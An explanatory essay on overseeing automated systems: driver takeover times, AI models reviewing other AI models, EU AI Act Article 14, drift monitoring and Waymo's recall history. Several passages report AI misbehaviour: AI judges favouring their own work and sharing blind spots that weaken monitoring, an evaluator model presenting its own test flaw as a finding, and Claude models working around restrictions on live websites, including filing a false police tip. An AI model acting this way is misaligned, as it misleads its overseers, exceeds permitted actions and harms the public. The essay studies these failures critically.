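Unlike a pharmacist, who can take another minute, a driver has to work out what is happening while the car keeps moving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, gave 26 people in a driving simulator non-urgent requests to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds.

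*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies, found a shorter average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. Many of those experiments used urgent requests, which people respond to faster. Drivers need more time to regain steady control after they touch the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that they took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

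At 108 km/h a car travels 30 metres each second. It covers about 180 metres in the median reader's 6.1 seconds, 780 metres in the slowest driver's 26 seconds, and 1.2 km in 40 seconds. If its sensors detect a stopped lorry 250 metres ahead, the driver has at most 8.3 seconds. Most people can take the wheel in that time, but some can't, and the car needs part of that distance to brake.

Designing for the average time therefore leaves the slower half of drivers without enough warning. Takeover requests suit limits that the car can predict well ahead, such as the end of a mapped motorway. For sudden hazards, the car has to brake or steer by itself, and it needs a fallback for drivers who never respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, follows this approach. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after the request before starting its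 own manoeuvre to reduce the risk.

Unanticipated situations are the hardest case, because a car can't give early warning of a problem it hasn't recognised. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for an inattentive driver to respond to any warning. A system that relies on its operator to catch such failures needs that person to watch throughout, which people do poorly.

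### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer costs little, reads quickly and doesn't get bored. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 1% of outputs are wrong and get through. If the reviewer relies on the same false assumption that caused half the errors, it misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so 3% get through. The backup on Ariane 501 failed for a similar reason, because it was identical to the primary system.

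Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can reproduce the same popular mistake or lack the same obscure fact. Companies also train them on similar human preferences, which may bias both the author model and the reviewer model towards fluent, confident answers.

Experiments show that models' errors overlap, but not how much each cause contributes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

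Changing the supplier only partly helps. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs from 15 models in five families and found that mixing families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot. The paper also tested probes, which assess a claim using a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

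Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that shares Astra's judgement could approve that report.

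More capable AI models are not necessarily less biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which this bias was no weaker in more advanced models and was sometimes stronger.

AI reviewers can still catch many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. This is compatible with the studies of shared error, because reviewers whose misses are partly correlated still catch some different errors. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. He did not count false alarms, which also add up when a company combines several reviewers.

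A company should measure how often an AI reviewer misses errors that people have confirmed, and repeat the test when the reviewer or the model it reviews changes. Adding a different kind of check, such as running the code, recalculating a dose or measuring how quickly a robot slows down, will usually help more than adding another language model, because these checks do not depend on what a model learned from the web. People are still useful for judging whether the right things are being checked, although they too may overlook what is missing.

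### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

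These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Road vehicles have separate approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Some laboratory results may exaggerate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online participants judged unfamiliar cases. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model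 for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually identified an AI assistant's false statements and made fewer errors overall when working with it.

The evidence that awareness helps is much weaker. Physicians in Qazi and co-authors' trial had already completed AI training, but it did not protect them from wrong advice. The power to override a system also achieves little if the reviewer doesn't notice the error, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't notice when an agent proposed a dangerous command. The rule requiring two people has a better rationale, but results on double searching are mixed, so a second person is not a reliable safeguard either, especially if they can see the first person's answer.

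Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which gives a provider good reason to measure how often reviewers catch errors under realistic conditions, even though the article sets no maximum miss rate and does not require planted errors. None of these trials suggests that a warning about automation bias in the manual would be enough, though it would be cheaper.

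## Responding to failures after deployment

Even well-designed review lets some errors through, and some of these reach the public. The damage then depends on how quickly the builders notice a failure and whether their repair removes its cause or only handles the cases they have seen. Waymo's filings with US regulators describe several repairs in enough detail to compare them.

### The repair cycle

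Suppose the hospital delivery robot slides into a trolley on a newly washed floor. A sensible response has six steps:

1. Notice the failure, and check whether similar ones have already happened.
2. Restrict the operating conditions, for example by keeping the robot off floors that cleaners have just washed.
3. Find the cause, such as a braking distance that someone measured only on dry floors.
4. Fix it, perhaps by lowering the robot's speed.
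5. Test for side effects. A slower robot may hold up beds in a corridor or deliver an urgent medicine late.
6. Widen the operating conditions again, one ward at a time.

The hospital can restrict the robot before anyone knows the cause, because it only needs to know roughly where the failures happen. Regulators can also impose such restrictions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules in April 2026 that let it limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Waymo fell far short of that standard during the San Francisco power cut.

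Operators need statistical evidence before they widen the operating conditions again. If repaired cars encounter enough road closures without entering one, operators can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, but ten cars encountering the same closure count as roughly one trial.

### Monitoring for drift when correct answers arrive late

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or results after release. It is hardest to notice when the correct answers arrive late. Suppose a clinic's program reads 1,000 skin photographs a week and biopsy results take six weeks. If the program gets worse, it will read 6,000 more photographs before the first biopsy results reveal the change.

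Builders can monitor the inputs in the meantime. They compare features such as brightness, camera type and patients' ages in recent photographs with those from a period when the program worked well. This check would detect a new camera on the first day. But it also raises alarms for harmless changes, and it misses concept shift, as when the post office's prices went up but the parcels stayed the same. Builders can monitor the outputs too. If the share of photographs that the program calls suspicious jumps from 5% to 9%, either the patients or the program has changed, but the jump doesn't show which.

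To learn whether errors have increased, the clinic needs correct answers for some photographs early. Suppose a specialist checks 50 random photographs each week, and the program normally gets 4% wrong. An alarm set to go off at five or more errors will give a false warning about one week in 20. If the error rate triples to 12%, the alarm has about a 73% chance of detecting the change in any one week and 93% within two weeks.

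The late results are still useful, but the clinic should group them by the date of the photograph so that errors from before and after a change aren't mixed together. The results can also be unrepresentative, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that the program classified as harmless, and some of its misses may therefore never appear.

### School buses in 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traces this to an old feature and a new prediction method.

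The old feature was meant to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear a path.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
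| Mid-September | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on, the first known case |
| 25 September | A Waymo car commits the first of 12 violations that lead to citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 cars |
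| 14 November | A car commits the last of the 12 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's engineers had foreseen the situation, since the cars had instructions for school buses, but they missed how a new component would affect an old one. The old feature had not caused this problem before the update changed its inputs, much as Ariane 5 gave Ariane 4's alignment routine larger numbers. Tests of the prediction method alone might have shown an improvement. Testers would have had to run the whole system through school-bus encounters again to find the fault.

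Waymo's monitoring caught the first event, but its staff only later recognised it as the start of a series. They took 38 days to decide on a fix and another 18 to install it on every car. Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime, so the company appears to have skipped the second step of the cycle. NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

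The fix gave staying still for a school bus priority over clearing its path, but the incidents continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and NHTSA keeps its incident total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

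A fix may have helped even when most incidents happened after it, if the later period is longer. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 20 in the 40 weeks after it. The weekly rate fell from 1.5 to 0.5, but the later incidents show that the fix left some causes in place.

One of those causes was a remote employee's error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past. New priorities in the software could not prevent this, because the car acted on a wrong answer from the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the employee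 replied. They may have made the bus look inactive, but the NTSB has not determined why the employee was wrong.

### Flooded roads in April 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but it was the wrong response here because deep water can make even a slow car lose control.

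The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 cars. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

The restriction was quick to impose and required no new driving software, but it didn't change how a car responded to deep water. It therefore depended on Waymo predicting where floods would occur. It also applied only to higher-speed roads, so it may not have covered the San Francisco streets where floods stopped several cars in November.

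### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo had more trouble with construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make its cars better at detecting closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

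The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the May entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software wrongly prioritised one reasonable aim over another.

Waymo's June update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July, perhaps because passengers came back later than the cars.

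Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eleven more cars then entered closed lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The June update may therefore have seemed to work for up to three months, long enough for staff to start trusting it.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November, between the two groups of entries, to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. If the dates are right, three cars entered lanes marked off with cones three days later. But *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates a group of three entries on Route 101 to 5 November. If both accounts describe the same three cars, the entries may have come before the update, in which case they would not show whether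 it worked.

The police incident happened during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, which gives crews time to clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass patrol cars doing this on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

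California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November and announced the ban six days later (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents that led to the ban had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Before its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

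Two more recalls followed on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one was for closed freeway lanes, and that Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand at intersections. After a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer, and the car had a collision. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

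### Which failures were foreseen

| Failure | Was the situation foreseen? | What the repair covered | What it missed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Yes, but not the effect of new predictions on an old feature | The priority between waiting and clearing a path | Later passings, including one after wrong remote advice |
| Driving into flood water | Yes, the car detected it | Avoiding higher-speed roads when floods are likely | The car's response to deep water, and floods on slower streets |
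| Entering freeway construction zones | Yes | Recognition, priority and speed | Eleven more entries into closed lanes |
| Trying to pass a traffic break | Perhaps not | Staying off freeways | How the car should respond when it returns |
| Losing sight of an officer | Partly, since the car followed the officer at first | Responses to manual signals at intersections | Too recent to judge |

The traffic break is the best candidate for a situation that Waymo's engineers did not anticipate. They had considered emergency vehicles in construction zones, but possibly not a police car weaving across an open road to hold traffic back. The two November recalls concern closed lanes and intersections, so neither clearly covers traffic breaks.

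Most of the other failures involved situations that the designers had listed. The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much new kinds of failure contributed. It uses the share of events that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Waymo's record includes at least 13 school-bus events, 24 entries into closed freeway areas, and one event in each of the other three categories, so the estimated chance is 3/40, or 7.5%.

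This estimate is probably too low. Companies tend to file recalls for failures that repeat, and several cars sometimes made the same error on the same day. Even so, most of the failures in these filings happened in known situations that the cars handled badly.

### Failures in Anthropic's tests

Software agents can fail where nobody is watching. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

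Some of these actions happened during evaluations. An evaluation can affect the outside world if the test environment has a live internet connection, even if the developer doesn't expect it to. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

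Workers and other drivers can see a car in a closed lane, but a false tip that an AI model submits on a website may look like any other, and the people who receive it may not know that a model sent it. The developer therefore has to find such failures in its own logs, which requires an automatic check or someone with a reason to read them.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this protects against causes that nobody has identified yet. But it also makes the tests less informative about how a model will behave when it has access to live websites, and simulated websites could only partly make up for that.

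### Whether repeated repairs lead to safety

Hogan expects Waymo's cars to learn the remaining situations "recall by recall". This process has an advantage over human learning because one update reached more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, while what one driver learns stays mostly with that driver. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn lane closures, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company also restricted operations quickly after the flood and the May construction-zone entries.

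TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues instead that expansion is exposing edge cases faster than the software can handle them. But it also notes that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, which weakens that argument. If construction zones are ordinary, repeated failures in them are evidence of incomplete repairs rather than a steady stream of new cases.

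A simple model shows how both views could be partly right. Let F be the number of unresolved faults in a system. Each month, repairs remove a share *r* of them, while updates and new territory add *a* more:

F_next = (1 − r)F + a

The number of faults settles at a/r, where a is the number of new faults each month and r is the fraction of existing faults that repairs remove each month. If repairs remove half the faults each month and two new ones appear, a system that starts with 20 faults has 12 after a month, then 8, 6 and 5, and levels off at 4. The early months look like steady progress towards zero. The level doubles to 8 if the company expands faster and adds four faults a month, or if repairs remove only a quarter of the faults.

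Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault, and its June 2026 repair did not fix the construction-zone problem fully enough to stop it from returning. Slower expansion would help mainly with new faults like the first, and broader repairs with old ones like the second.

Fleet growth can also raise the total number of failures even as each car becomes safer. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. If the fleet grew to that size from 4,488 cars, the failure rate per car would have to fall by 78% to keep the total number of failures the same. Passengers would benefit from the lower rate, but a city's road crews would encounter as many misdirected cars as before.

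On the evidence so far, the cycle has made particular failures less likely but has not reliably eliminated them. The filings on school buses and the spring construction zones include counts of events, but not of the stopped buses or closures that the cars handled correctly. Without those totals, nobody outside the company can calculate whether a repair lowered the failure rate. Before lifting the freeway ban, California could ask Waymo for the failure rate before and after each update, and for results from closures that its engineers did not use to develop the fix.
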